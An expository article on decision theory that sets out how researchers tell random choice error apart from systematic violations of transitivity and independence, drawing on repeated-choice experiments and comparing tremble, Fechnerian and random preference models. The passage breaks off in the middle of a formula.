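# Random error and systematic violation in human choice data

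## What separates a choice error from a preference violation?

Decision theorists usually describe a rational chooser as someone with fixed preferences that satisfy a few simple rules, or axioms. Real people often answer the same question differently on different occasions, and their choices also break the axioms in patterns that recur across experiments. Economists and psychologists have argued since the 1950s about how much of the pattern reflects people's preferences and how much comes from inconsistency. The argument is hard to settle because the inconsistency and the recurring violations appear in the same data.

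In *Money-Pump Arguments*, a philosophical defence of the axioms, Gustafsson (2022) imagines an academic in 1955 with three possible contracts: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). Suppose she chooses once from each pair, picking A over B, B over C, and C over A. No ranking of the three contracts produces those choices.

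### Three explanations of one cycle

She may have slipped. Perhaps she ranks the contracts by prestige (A, then B, then C) and misread a figure on the last question. But she would also give the same three answers if she ranked them B, C, A and slipped on A against B, or ranked them C, A, B and slipped on B against C. Even an observer who knew she had made exactly one mistake could not tell which answer was wrong.

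She may also have held different rankings at different moments, each of them coherent. If she was thinking of prestige for two questions and rent for the third, every answer matched what she wanted when she gave it. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, describe a doctoral student who offers his adviser a choice of two meeting places three times a week. Over 30 offers of each pair, the adviser chooses the alumni centre over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times. The student starts to doubt her rationality. But she always picks the place nearer to where she has just taught, and she teaches next to the alumni centre on Mondays, the library on Wednesdays and the coffee shop on Fridays. Her ranking by distance is coherent on each day, and the three rankings together produce a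 cycle of two-thirds majorities.

The remaining possibility is that the cycle reflects how she really chooses. Suppose she takes the better-paid job whenever the salaries differ by more than $500, and otherwise takes the one with the grander title. A and B differ by $500, as do B and C, so she goes by title and picks A over B and B over C. A and C differ by $1,000, so she goes by salary and picks C. She would make the same choices if asked again tomorrow. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, analysed rules of this form, known as lexicographic semiorders. They are more sensible than they may seem. His example is an employer who knows that intelligence scores are imprecise, and so hires the more experienced candidate when two scores differ by three points or less.

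The core preference is the stable part of a person's preference that a model assumes underlies their varying choices. It may or may not obey the axioms. For the academic who slips, it is one ranking; for the adviser, it is the set of rankings she moves among, with the frequency of each; for the academic with the $500 rule, it is the cycle itself. Choice error, or noise, is variation in answers to the same question that does not come from a change in the core preference. The adviser's variation counts as choice error under this definition, although she made no mistake. A systematic violation is a breach of an axiom by the core preference itself, so it recurs in the same direction. Of the three explanations, only the stable cycle involves a systematic violation.

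Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, consider other explanations for inconsistent answers. The experimenter may have treated two options as the same when the chooser did not, as with a dollar now and a dollar in ten minutes. The chooser may also be indifferent. A person who does not care which contract she gets, but has to name one each time, might as well flip a coin, and three fair coin flips produce a cycle in one direction or the other a quarter of the time. But Davidson and Marschak thought that a researcher who attributed every inconsistency to indifference would find indifference nearly everywhere.

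### Preferences and the axioms

To prefer x to y is to rank x above y. Researchers observe choices and infer preferences from them, and these inferences can be wrong.

The academic's answers appear to break transitivity, the axiom that a person who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. Economists like to represent preferences by utilities, numbers that are higher for more preferred options. A cycle makes this impossible, because A would need a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A.

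Expected utility theory extends the idea to gambles. It assigns a utility u(o) to each outcome o, multiplies each utility by the probability of the outcome, and adds up the products. The person prefers whichever gamble has the larger sum. Suppose someone finds $600 for certain exactly as good as a gamble with a 40% chance of $500 and a 60% chance of $1,000. The zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary, so we can set u($500) = 0 and u($1,000) = 1. Then u($600) = 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. For gambles with finitely many outcomes, the theory follows from four axioms, including transitivity and independence.

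Independence requires that if a person prefers x to y, she also prefers a lottery that gives x with probability t, and some third thing z otherwise, to a lottery that gives y with probability t and the same z otherwise. Suppose she prefers $50 for certain to an 80% chance of $70. Now suppose she has only a one-in-four chance of receiving whichever she picks, and gets nothing otherwise. Her options become a 25% chance of $50 and a 20% chance of $70. With u($0) = 0, her original choice implies that u($50) is greater than 0.8 × u($70), and dividing both sides by four gives 0.25 × u($50) greater than 0.2 × u($70). She should therefore still choose the lottery for $50. Many people switch to the lottery for $70, a pattern called the common ratio effect. Here too, a person who switches might have made a mistake on one of the questions, been more willing to take risks on one of them, or have a stable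 preference for certainty that expected utility theory does not allow.

### Why one answer per question is not enough

We can compare these possibilities by treating each answer as a random draw. The choice probability p(x,y) is the probability that a given chooser picks x when offered x and y. If she has to pick one of the two, p(x,y) and p(y,x) add up to 1.

The table gives the academic's choice probabilities under invented but reasonable numbers. With the fixed ranking, she ranks the options A, B, C and makes an error on one question in ten. With the shifting rankings, she draws A, B, C; B, C, A; or C, A, B with equal probability for each question. With the stable cycle, she follows the $500 rule and again makes an error on one question in ten. The last column multiplies the probabilities in each row to give the chance that she produces the cycle when she answers each question once.

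| Explanation | p(A,B) | p(B,C) | p(C,A) | Chance of the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ranking with slips | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Shifting rankings | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Stable cycle with slips | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.73 |

People with stable cyclic preferences are about nine times as likely to produce the cycle as people with a fixed ranking, but if they are rare, many of the cycles will still come from people with a fixed ranking. Suppose that 90 of 100 people have the fixed ranking and ten have the cyclic preferences. About seven of the 90 produce the cycle by accident, and about seven of the ten produce it because they prefer that way. So half of the cyclic answers come from people whose preferences are transitive. A researcher could correct for this if she knew how often people make errors, but she can't measure that directly with only one answer per question.

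Counting cycles does not solve the problem, because a single reversed preference can create one cycle or many. Regenwetter and colleagues illustrate this with the whole numbers from 0 to 101. If a person prefers 0 to 2 but otherwise always prefers the larger number, her preferences contain one cycle. If the one pair she reverses is 0 and 101 instead, they contain 100 cycles, because each number in between forms a cycle with 0 and 101. In both cases, changing one answer would make her preferences a perfect ranking.

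Asking the academic each question 20 times makes it much easier to distinguish the fixed ranking from the stable cycle, because she picks C over A about twice if her ranking is fixed and about 18 times if her preferences form a stable cycle. The shifting rankings are harder to distinguish from the stable cycle, since the majority choices form the same cycle in both cases and only the size of the majorities differs.

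### What depends on the answer

The explanations lead to different forecasts. If the academic is offered A and C again, she will probably switch to A if she has a fixed ranking, but will almost certainly take C again if she has a stable cycle.

These cases also call for different advice. Someone who slipped only needs to look again and choose by her own ranking. The adviser doesn't need correcting, although her student would benefit from learning her timetable. Asking again doesn't help someone whose preferences form a stable cycle. She has to give up one of her three answers or reject transitivity, and few people seem to want to reject it. When Tversky explained the axiom to his participants, they were almost certain that their preferences obeyed it.

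In tests of a theory, an assumption about noise can decide whether a set of answers counts as a violation. Another student's adviser picks the alumni centre over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the alumni centre over the coffee shop 70% of the time. She cannot be choosing by distance, even though she looks more rational than the first adviser. The coffee shop can be nearer than the alumni centre only on a day when the library is nearer than the alumni centre or the coffee shop is nearer than the library. If she were choosing by distance, each of those would happen at most 10% of the time, so she would pick the coffee shop over the alumni centre at most 20% of the time, but she picks it 30% of the time. Her choices fit a fixed ranking with occasional slips, but they don't fit any mixture of coherent rankings. The first adviser's choices fit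 a mixture of coherent rankings but not a fixed ranking with slips, so long as slips are less common than correct answers.

In real data, the number of people classified as intransitive can depend on how the analysis treats randomness. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) reanalysed data from a brain-imaging study, *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, in a commentary with the same title. The study's 30 participants had answered ten questions about lotteries 20 times each, and the original analysis used a numerical index to label 18 of them intransitive. Brown and colleagues instead compared explicit models of the randomness. Transitive models fitted 14 participants best, eight of them with a fixed ranking and noisy answers and six with shifting rankings. Models that permit intransitive preferences fitted seven best, and the evidence was too weak to classify the other nine.

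Butler, Isoni and Loomes (2012) point out in *Testing the ‘standard’ model of stochastic choice under risk* that many findings long treated as systematic violations of expected utility theory fit the theory under some assumptions about noise and contradict it under others. This does not make every violation an artefact. Butler and Pogrebna (2016), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries to provoke cycles and report that a cycle can be the most common pattern, even after they allow for explanations that combine randomness with transitive preferences.

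Finally, the two can differ in how easily other people profit from them. In Gustafsson's story the academic holds contract A, and the dean lets her swap it for C in return for $20. For another $20 he swaps C for B, and for another $20 he swaps B for A. Each trade suits one of her three preferences, but she ends up with the contract she started with and $60 less. This is a money pump: a sequence of trades, each acceptable to the chooser, that returns them to their starting point with less money. If her cycle is stable, the dean can repeat the trades. If she ranks the contracts A, B, C, he can't take anything until she makes a mistake. Even with a stable cycle, a chooser who foresees the whole series can turn down a trade. Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats this simple pump and builds others to get around it. How much anyone could actually lose depends on the kind of noise.

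### Where the problem came from

Psychologists knew about variable answers before the issue mattered much to economists. In the 1920s Louis Leon Thurstone studied how people compare pairs of stimuli, such as two lights, and noted that the same person could rank the same pair differently on different occasions. If someone called one light brighter more than half the time, he treated it as the brighter one for that person.

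The idea reached economics through an attempt to measure utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out axioms for expected utility in 1944, and the statistician Frederick Mosteller wanted to try measuring it in real people. He and the psychologist Philip Nogee published the result as *An Experimental Measurement of Utility* (1951). According to Moscati's *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s* (2016), ten Harvard undergraduates and five National Guardsmen repeatedly decided whether to bet that they could beat a displayed poker hand by rolling five dice. They collected a stated sum if they won and paid five cents if they lost.

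Mosteller and Nogee found that people accepted a bet more often as the prize grew, whereas fixed textbook preferences would have each person switch from always refusing to always accepting once the prize was large enough. Following Thurstone, they defined a person as indifferent to a bet when he accepted it half the time, and they used these points to draw his utility curve. One undergraduate's choices were too erratic to yield a curve. The other participants' curves predicted choices over more complicated bets in roughly the right direction, though less well than the experimenters had hoped.

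In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published evidence of patterned violations, using choice problems in which the answers many people find natural break independence in the same direction. Tversky did something similar for transitivity in 1969, with gambles designed to produce cycles in a predicted direction. He tried to allow for variation in people's answers by counting x as preferred to y only if the person chose x more than half the time. He argued that a cycle among these majority choices could not come from inconsistency alone. The first adviser's choices are a counterexample, and Regenwetter and colleagues use it to reopen the question that Tversky's experiment had seemed to settle.

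## How often do people change their answer to a repeated choice, and why?

A repeated-choice design puts the same choice to the same person more than once. This is the most direct way to find out how much people's answers vary, but it is easy to do badly. If the second question comes straight after the first, people may remember their answer and repeat it, so researchers try to keep each answer from influencing the next. If the choice is between two lotteries and the same one always appears on the left, someone who clicks the left-hand option every time will look perfectly consistent.

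In *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) took the usual precautions when they asked 103 students in Zurich to choose between lotteries. Each student saw 37 pairs of lotteries four times, never twice in a row, and 20 other pairs once. The researchers balanced which lottery appeared on which side of the screen. They told students what they had won only at the end, so that earlier results could not affect later answers.

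If experimenters paid for every answer, a participant who saw the same pair of lotteries twice could sensibly choose the safe one once and the risky one once to spread the risk. Experimenters therefore usually pay for one randomly selected choice. Someone who obeys expected utility theory should then treat each question as if it were the only one.

### How often the answers change

Starmer and Sugden (1989), in *Probability and Juxtaposition Effects*, repeated questions within a single session and found that people reversed their first answer in 26.5% of the repeated choices. Ballinger and Wilcox (1997), in *Decisions, Error and Heterogeneity*, found a reversal rate of about 21% over a similarly short gap. Hey and Orme (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, left days between the two rounds and found a rate of about 25%, even though their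 participants could say they were indifferent rather than choose. A longer gap doesn't seem to produce many more reversals, but the comparison is rough because the experiments used different lotteries.

The reversal rate depends much more on which lotteries people are asked to compare. In Wu's *An Empirical Test of Ordinal Independence* (1994), it ranged from 5% for some pairs to 45% for others, where flipping a fair coin for every answer would give 50%.

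Some experiments report much larger numbers because they count the people who switch instead of the choices that change. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked 80 undergraduates in Los Angeles ten questions about lotteries, three times each, with other questions in between and no warning about the repeats. Ninety per cent of the students changed their answer to at least one question. Nearly all of the switching came from four questions, and between 39% and 51% of the students switched on each of them. If switching on one of those questions had been unrelated to switching on the others, about 91% of the students would have switched at least once.

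These figures can be converted into reversal rates. When a person's three answers to a question are not all the same, one differs from the other two, so two of the three pairs of answers disagree. A question on which 39% to 51% of people give mixed answers therefore has a reversal rate of 26% to 34%, which is fairly close to the older results. On each of the other six questions, at most 6% of the students switched.

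### Close calls

Agranov and Ortoleva called those four questions "hard" because neither lottery was an obvious winner. In one, the students chose between an even chance of 10 or 90 tokens and a lottery that paid 32, 45, 45 or 56 tokens with equal probability (20 tokens were worth a dollar). In an "easy" question, they chose between 100 tokens for certain and a lottery that paid 20 tokens three times out of four and 101 otherwise.

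Agranov and Ortoleva doubted the obvious explanation for switching, that people do it when they value the two options about equally. Once their analysis accounted for whether a question was hard or easy, the difference in expected utility between the lotteries did little to improve predictions of who would switch.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reply that the "hard" and "easy" labels already reflected how close the options were in value. Agranov and Ortoleva had picked the hard questions from a pilot in which people split about evenly and took a long time to decide, both signs that the options are close in value. The average payouts differ by at most 7.25 tokens in the hard pairs and by at least 15 in the easy ones, so no analysis of these questions could easily separate difficulty from closeness in value.

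The Zurich experiment filled the gap with 30 new pairs. The researchers estimated each student's utility function from the 20 unrepeated pairs, then used it to predict how far apart in utility the lotteries in the repeated pairs would be for that student. If they had estimated utilities from the repeated answers, a student who switched would have looked close to indifferent by construction.

Students gave mixed answers on about 50% of the hard pairs, 16% of the new pairs and 1.5% of the easy ones. Across the 37 pairs, the correlation between consistency and the estimated gap in expected utility was 0.71. People choose more consistently between two options when they value them further apart, which researchers call a strength-of-preference effect. Mosteller and Nogee saw the same pattern in 1951, when people accepted a bet more often as the prize grew.

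The dispute about difficulty isn't quite over, because the "hard" label on the pairs borrowed from Agranov and Ortoleva still predicted switching in Zurich after the researchers controlled for the estimated gap in utility. They attribute this to the overlap between the two measures. That seems plausible, especially since any estimate of a student's utility function will be imprecise, but difficulty could still have some effect of its own.

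In one clear exception to the rule about close values, people notice when one option is at least as good as the other in every respect and better in some, and they choose it almost every time, even if the difference is small. Only four of the 103 Zurich students ever changed their answer when choosing between 98 and 103 tokens, both for certain. This is hard to reconcile with any model in which errors depend only on the gap in value.

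### Practice and ties

People may change their answers because they are still working out what they want. If so, their answers should become more consistent with practice. Hey (2001), in *Does Repetition Improve Consistency?*, asked people the same 100 questions in five separate sessions and found that some people's answers did become more consistent.

Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024), in *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, found a more general improvement. Their 308 participants in Britain and Germany faced the same 15 sets of two to four lotteries five times, without feedback, and could avoid a choice at a small expected cost. In the last round, 57.5% made choices that fitted a strict ranking of the lotteries, nearly twice the share in the first round. The share whose choices fitted expected utility theory also nearly doubled, to 40%. These figures measure consistency within a round rather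 than reversals between rounds, but they suggest that people can learn something about their preferences just by facing the same choices again. Participants who improved scored higher on cognitive tests than those who didn't.

People may also switch because they are indifferent between the options. Davidson and Marschak worried that indifference could explain away nearly everything, so Dohmen and Gerasimou check whether a participant's other choices are consistent with a tie. If her switching means that A and B are equally good for her, and she always picks A over C, then she must also always pick B over C. About a quarter of the participants passed this kind of test on all 75 of their decisions, and about half of that group had at least one tie. So ties can account for all the switching of perhaps one participant in eight.

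For most other people, exact ties are probably too rare to explain much. Hey and Orme's participants reversed a quarter of their choices even though they could declare a tie. In a near-tie, a person still slightly prefers A, but a small disturbance can lead them to choose B.

### Switching on purpose

Agranov and Ortoleva suspected that many people change their answers intentionally, which researchers call deliberate randomisation. To test this, they had the same 80 students answer seven of the ten questions again, each three times in a row, after the spaced questions and a short investment task. The students knew in advance that each question would come up three times.

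Someone whose answers vary with her mood should be consistent when the repeats are seconds apart, because her mood will hardly change in that time. Someone who misjudges the lotteries should also be consistent, unless she judges them again. But 71% of the students gave mixed answers to at least one question. On each hard question, between 33% and 48% switched, only slightly fewer than when the repeats were far apart.

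The students also answered the repeats quickly. On hard questions they took a median of seven seconds over the first answer and two seconds over each repeat, which is about as long as they needed to move the mouse when one option was plainly better. Many of them seem to have decided on all three answers while looking at the first screen.

At the end, students who had switched during the announced repeats were asked to explain why in an unpaid questionnaire. Two assistants who did not know the research question sorted the replies, and they agreed on how to classify 52 students who had switched. Of these, 41 (79%) said they had switched deliberately, mostly to hedge or diversify. Six had changed their minds, one was indifferent, and nobody reported a mistake. The remaining four gave no answer or said they hadn't switched.

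In the first part of Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment, each question also appeared a fourth time, with the option of paying one token (five cents) to let a simulated coin decide. Twenty-nine per cent of the students paid for the coin at least once. Someone who is exactly indifferent has no reason to pay for it, since she could pick either lottery for free.

People can hedge by varying their answers even when only one will count. Suppose a student picks the risky lottery twice and the safe one once, and the experimenter draws one of the three answers at random for payment. The student then faces a mixture of the two lotteries, with a two-thirds chance of getting the risky one and a one-third chance of getting the safe one.

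People may change their answers because they strictly prefer a mixture of the two lotteries to either one alone. This preference violates independence. Under expected utility theory, the mixture's expected utility is an average of the expected utilities of the two lotteries, so it can never exceed the higher of them. If this preference is why people switch, their changing answers reflect a systematic violation in their core preferences rather than choice error.

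Agranov and Ortoleva illustrate such a preference with a theory by Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger, Ortoleva and Riella, in which a person has several utility functions instead of one. For each utility function v, she works out the certainty equivalent of a lottery p, which is the sure amount she would find exactly as good as the lottery. She then judges the lottery by the lowest of these amounts:

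V(p) = the minimum over all v of v⁻¹(E[v(p)]),

where E[v(p)] is the expected utility of p according to v, and v⁻¹ turns it back into money.

An invented example shows how this can make a coin flip attractive. Lottery P pays $80 with probability 75% and nothing otherwise. Lottery Q pays $20 with probability 75% and $180 otherwise. One of the person's utility functions reflects a fear of ending up with very little, so each dollar below $20 counts five times as much as a dollar above it. The other reflects a lack of interest in large prizes, so each dollar above $80 counts a fifth as much as a dollar below it.

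| | Worth under the first function | Worth under the second function | Her valuation (the lower) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | $40 | $60 | $40 |
| Q | $60 | $40 | $40 |
| Fair coin flip between P and Q | $50 | $50 | $50 |

P does badly under the first function because it might pay nothing, and Q does badly under the second because so much of its value comes from the $180 prize. The coin flip is tolerable under both. If this person were offered P and Q several times, with one answer to be paid, they would want to pick each half the time.

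The same caution would also make her favour certainty, since a sure amount is worth the same under every utility function. The theory therefore predicts that people who randomise will tend to show violations of the kind Allais described. In Agranov and Ortoleva's data, the two were only weakly correlated, at 0.22 for announced repeats and 0.19 for spaced ones, and the correlation for spaced repeats could fairly easily have arisen by chance.

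### Do people also randomise when they don't expect a repeat?

About 61% of the students switched both when the repeats were spaced and when they were announced, but there was no switching when one option was clearly dominated. Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that deliberate randomisation mainly caused the switching in both cases. They acknowledge that this conclusion assumes a person's tastes don't vary randomly from one screen to the next when she knows the question is the same. If tastes can vary that way, they can't use this test to distinguish random tastes from a deliberate plan.

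Alós-Ferrer and colleagues think that such variation is quite possible, because the brain may revalue the options each time, with some noise. They also point out that a warning about repeats may suggest to people that the experimenter wants varied answers. They accept that announced repeats give convincing evidence that some people like to randomise, but they object to extending this conclusion to spaced repeats, which most experiments use to measure noise.

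The Zurich experiment tested the extension directly. After the spaced questions, the students saw each of the 37 pairs again and could choose an urn with four balls, each marked with one of the two lotteries. A student who wanted a three-quarters chance of lottery A could pick the urn with three A balls. If she had been trying to get this mixture in her earlier answers, she should have chosen A in three of the four spaced repeats.

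Students chose a mixed urn 945 times, and the urn matched their earlier answers in only 15% of those cases. The students couldn't be expected to match perfectly, since they didn't know how many repeats were coming. But a student who had privately randomised with the same probabilities as her urn, independently each time, would have matched it about 40% of the time. In 61% of the 945 cases, the student had earlier chosen the same lottery all four times. Private randomisation would have produced this only about a quarter of the time.

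The two kinds of behaviour are related, though. Students chose a mixed urn for 51% of the pairs on which they had been inconsistent and 19% of those on which they had been consistent. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues suggest that near-indifference leads to both. It makes unplanned switching more likely, and it makes a mixture more appealing, or at least less of a loss. This would explain why the same people and questions produced switching in both parts of Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment.

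In a later online experiment with 221 people, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues asked about spaced repeats. About 90% of the participants had noticed that some questions were repeated, and 84% of those said they had tried to be consistent. Of the 31 who hadn't tried, ten mentioned hedging or something similar, and 12 had changed their minds. In Los Angeles, by contrast, 79% reported deliberate switching. The wording of the questions may account for some of the difference. "Why did you do it?" prompts people to give a reason, and most people would rather say yes than no when asked whether they tried to be consistent. But the situations also differed, and it makes sense that people hedge more when they know exactly how many chances they will get.

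The same experiment offered coin flips at various prices. People chose the coin in 12% of choices when it was free and in 4.5% when it cost between 10 and 50 pence. A quarter of the participants paid for a coin flip at least once, which is close to the 29% of people who did so in Agranov and Ortoleva's Los Angeles experiment. A minority of people seem to have a real taste for randomising, but they act on it only occasionally.

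### What mouse movements add

Adamo and Coricelli, in *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, use mouse movements to defend the deliberate account. They repeated Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment with 49 students at the University of Southern California, who had to start moving the mouse as soon as the lotteries appeared. A student who was torn between the lotteries would therefore tend to drift towards one before choosing the other. The researchers measured the area between the mouse's actual path and a straight line to the chosen lottery, with a larger area suggesting more conflict.

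Switching was about as common as before: 84% of the students switched at least once when the repeats were spaced, and 65% when they were announced. With announced repeats, students moved the mouse along a roundabout path for the first answer and a much more direct one for the second and third, which fits the idea that they planned their answers at the start. With spaced repeats, the paths stayed equally roundabout, although the students got faster. They seem to have weighed the lotteries again each time a question came back.

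Adamo and Coricelli nevertheless think that most of the spaced switching was deliberate too. They set aside 12 students who they believe were making errors. These students had switched on questions where one option was plainly worse, and their mouse paths were more erratic when they switched. For the other 37, the paths were no more roundabout when a spaced answer differed from the student's first choice than when it matched. The researchers argue that if noise had caused these switches, the paths should have shown more conflict.

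This inference is weaker than the rest of their evidence. A student whose tastes had shifted since the last repeat would also have moved towards her new favourite without special hesitation, and she would not have been randomising on purpose. On the hard questions, students who switched in the spaced part were not noticeably more likely to switch in the announced part, which is also awkward for their account. With 49 students, the experiment could easily have missed a modest relationship, but a common habit of hedging should have shown up most clearly on these questions.

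### Do people like the mixtures they choose?

Adeney (2026), in *Motivating Mixtures*, asked whether people who choose a mixture want it more than either of its ingredients. He recruited 900 people online and let some of them combine two lotteries with a slider. Later he offered those people a choice between their own mixture and one of the original lotteries.

Suppose someone chose a mixture of 70% A and 30% B. If she liked this mixture best, she should move the slider all the way to the mixture when she sees it next to A, because she could have had more of A the first time and turned it down. But if the 70% only means that she leans towards A and is unsure, A should look better to her than a mixture diluted with B, and she should put more than half the weight on A.

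Only 14.8% of the informative answers fitted a strict taste for the mixture, even though Adeney also counted people who put 90% of the weight on it. Random slider settings would have fitted 18% of the time. In another version, where people gave ten answers to each question instead of using a slider, knowing that one of them might determine their payment, the figure was 11.4%. The idea that people lean one way and choose noisily fitted 76% and 78% of the answers in these two versions, but it makes a much looser prediction. Random settings would have satisfied it about 60% of the time, or 68% given the mixtures that people had actually chosen in the first part.

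Some people may have failed to recognise their own mixtures. In a third version, Adeney told participants that each question would include a preferred lottery from the first part, and the share whose choices fitted a strict preference for mixtures rose to 23.7%, more than chance would produce. Participants also tended to avoid lotteries with many possible outcomes, and a mixture usually has more outcomes than the lotteries it combines, so the test may understate how much people like to mix. Even allowing for both effects, most of the mixtures don't seem to have been the options participants liked best.

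Someone who sets a slider to 70% in Adeney's study has mixed on purpose, whatever her reasons. She may choose a mix because she can't decide, without liking it any better than the lottery she leans towards. Even then, her answer is some evidence of her core preference. The weights in Adeney's data support this, since people gave a lottery about 12 percentage points more weight for every dollar by which its average payout exceeded the other's.

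## What do the main models of random choice assume and predict?

To infer someone's core preference from answers that vary, a researcher has to assume something about why they vary. Most models start with a theory of preference, usually expected utility theory, and add randomness at one point. In the tremble model, a person knows what she prefers but sometimes answers at random. In a model with Fechnerian noise, she misjudges what each option is worth to her, so she makes more mistakes when the options are close in value. In the random preference model, she judges the options correctly, but her tastes change from one question to the next. All three models describe unplanned switching, so they don't cover people who vary their answers because they prefer a mixture.

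One chooser can illustrate all three. She can have $50 for certain or an 80% chance of $70, and her utility for an amount of money z is

u(z) = z^(1−r) / (1−r),

where r measures her risk aversion. At r = 0 she cares only about the average payout, and the higher r is, the more she will give up to avoid risk. (At r = 1 the formula breaks down and economists use the natural logarithm of z.) Write V(x) for the value that her core preference gives to option x, which here is its expected utility. If r is 0.5, the sure $50 has a value of 14.14 and the gamble has a value of 0.8 × 16.73 = 13.39, so she prefers the $50.

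### Trembles

A person who trembles picks the option she prefers with probability 1 − ε and flips a coin otherwise. The coin lands on the better option half the time, so whenever V(x) is greater than V(y),

p(x,y) = 1 − ε/2.

If ε is 0.2, the chooser takes the sure $50 in 90% of choices. She would do so just as often if the gamble offered an 80% chance of $5.

*The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories* (Harless and Camerer, 1994) compared theories of risky choice across 23 sets of experimental data. It used a close relative of this model in which ε is the probability of picking the worse option. The model suited the comparison because a theory only has to predict which option a person prefers, not by how much. Suppose a theory implies that people who prefer the safe option on one question also prefer it on another, and that people err on one answer in ten. Someone who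 prefers the safe option both times will give two safe answers 81% of the time, two risky answers 1% of the time, and each of the two mixed patterns 9% of the time. Since such errors produce both mixed patterns equally often, a large surplus of one of them counts against the theory.

The model's weakness is that it assumes people make errors as often on obvious questions as on difficult ones. Over four repeats, the Zurich students switched at least once on about half of the hard pairs and 1.5% of the easy ones. If everyone had the same probability ε of picking the worse option, ε would have to be about 16% to produce the first figure and about 0.4% to produce the second, so no single value fits both.

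### Fechnerian noise

Gustav Fechner studied in the nineteenth century how well people can tell physical stimuli apart, and economists have named a family of choice models after him. In these models,

p(x,y) = F((V(x) − V(y))/σ).

The function F rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the two values are the same, and σ is the amount of noise. A common choice for F is the logistic function, F(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Hey and Orme used the normal distribution, which gives similar results.

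With logit noise and σ = 1, the chooser takes the sure $50 with probability F(14.14 − 13.39), or about 68%. Doubling the noise lowers this to 59%. If the sure amount rises to $60 with σ still at 1, the gap in value widens from 0.76 to 2.11 and she takes it 89% of the time. The model therefore implies the strength-of-preference effect that Mosteller and Nogee saw in 1951.

Researchers interpret σ in two ways. It may measure mistakes, such as misreading a probability or misjudging its importance. Or it may measure influences on the chooser that she knows about and the researcher doesn't, in which case she has made no mistake. The formula is the same either way, so a good fit doesn't show that people are getting their own preferences wrong.

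The model poorly predicts choices involving dominated options, which are worse than an alternative in some respect and better in none. For a student who cares only about average payouts, a sure 103 tokens beats a sure 98 by 5, and an even chance of 10 or 90 tokens beats the lottery on 32, 45, 45 or 56 tokens by 5.5. Because these gaps are nearly equal, Fechnerian noise with a constant σ implies nearly equal error rates. But the Zurich students hardly ever switched between the two sure amounts, and they often switched on hard pairs like the second.

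Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, make a more basic objection to adding independent noise to expected utility. In such a model, the chooser's preferences at any given moment never obey independence, even though the values without noise do. Suppose that at some moment noise adds 0.3 to the value of lottery x and subtracts 0.2 from the value of lottery y. Under expected utility theory, the value of a fair coin flip between x and y should then rise by 0.05, the average of the two changes. But the model treats the coin flip as a separate lottery with its own noise, which will almost certainly differ from 0.05.

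This objection is strong if the noise represents real changes in what people want, because the model was supposed to describe people with expected utility preferences. It is weaker if the noise consists of slips in evaluating lotteries, since there is no particular reason why slips should obey independence.

### Random preferences

Loomes and Sugden (1995), in *Incorporating a Stochastic Element into Decision Theories*, and Gul and Pesendorfer (2006), in *Random Expected Utility*, put the randomness into the utility function itself. For each question the chooser draws a complete utility function u and applies it to every option on offer. Then

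p(x,y) = the probability of drawing a u for which E[u(x)] is greater than E[u(y)],

where E[u(x)] is the expected utility of x.

Suppose the chooser's r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. She prefers the sure $50 to the 80% chance of $70 whenever r is above 0.34, so she chooses it 66% of the time. She may be more cautious on one question than on another, but she applies the same r to both options within a question.

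The random preference model solves the problem with dominated options. Every utility function that increases with money ranks 103 tokens above 98, so the chooser never picks the 98. She also never takes an 80% chance of $55 over a sure $50, since no r between 0 and 1 favours it. The model gives such choices a probability of zero, so a single one is enough to refute it. Because people occasionally make them, researchers who estimate random preferences usually add a small tremble.

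The random preference model also makes it harder to say what a mistake is, because it assumes that a person always picks what she wants at the time. In models with trembles or random errors, she can slip or misjudge a value and choose against her own core preference, and a researcher could in principle tell her so. Monroe (2018), in *Stochastic Models in Experimental Economics*, concludes that these models can support coherent judgements about which choices are better for the chooser, while the random preference model can't. A defender of the random preference model could reply that if a person's tastes really do shift, there is no fixed standard for her welfare, and any standard based on a core preference is made up.

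### Scaling down both gambles

The models also disagree about what happens when the chances of winning shrink. The table gives the chooser's probabilities, using the same numbers as before, for the original choice and for a version with both chances divided by four:

| Model | Takes $50 for certain over an 80% chance of $70 | Takes a 25% chance of $50 over a 20% chance of $70 |
|---|---|---|
| Tremble, ε = 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
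| Fechnerian noise, σ = 1 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Random preference, r between 0 and 1 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

Expected utility theory requires her to prefer the same option in both versions, and in the tremble model choice probabilities depend only on which option she prefers. With random preferences, each utility function she might draw also favours the same option in both versions. Gul and Pesendorfer turned this property into an axiom called linearity, which restates the independence axiom for choice probabilities. Under linearity, mixing both options with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, leaves the choice probability unchanged.

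With Fechnerian noise, by contrast, scaling divides the gap in value by four but leaves the noise unchanged, so the chooser's answers move closer to a 50–50 split. This matters a great deal for experiments on the common ratio effect.

Even this prediction depends on how the noise enters. Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, used a formula that builds on work by the psychologist Duncan Luce:

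p(x,y) = V(x)^(1/σ) / (V(x)^(1/σ) + V(y)^(1/σ)).

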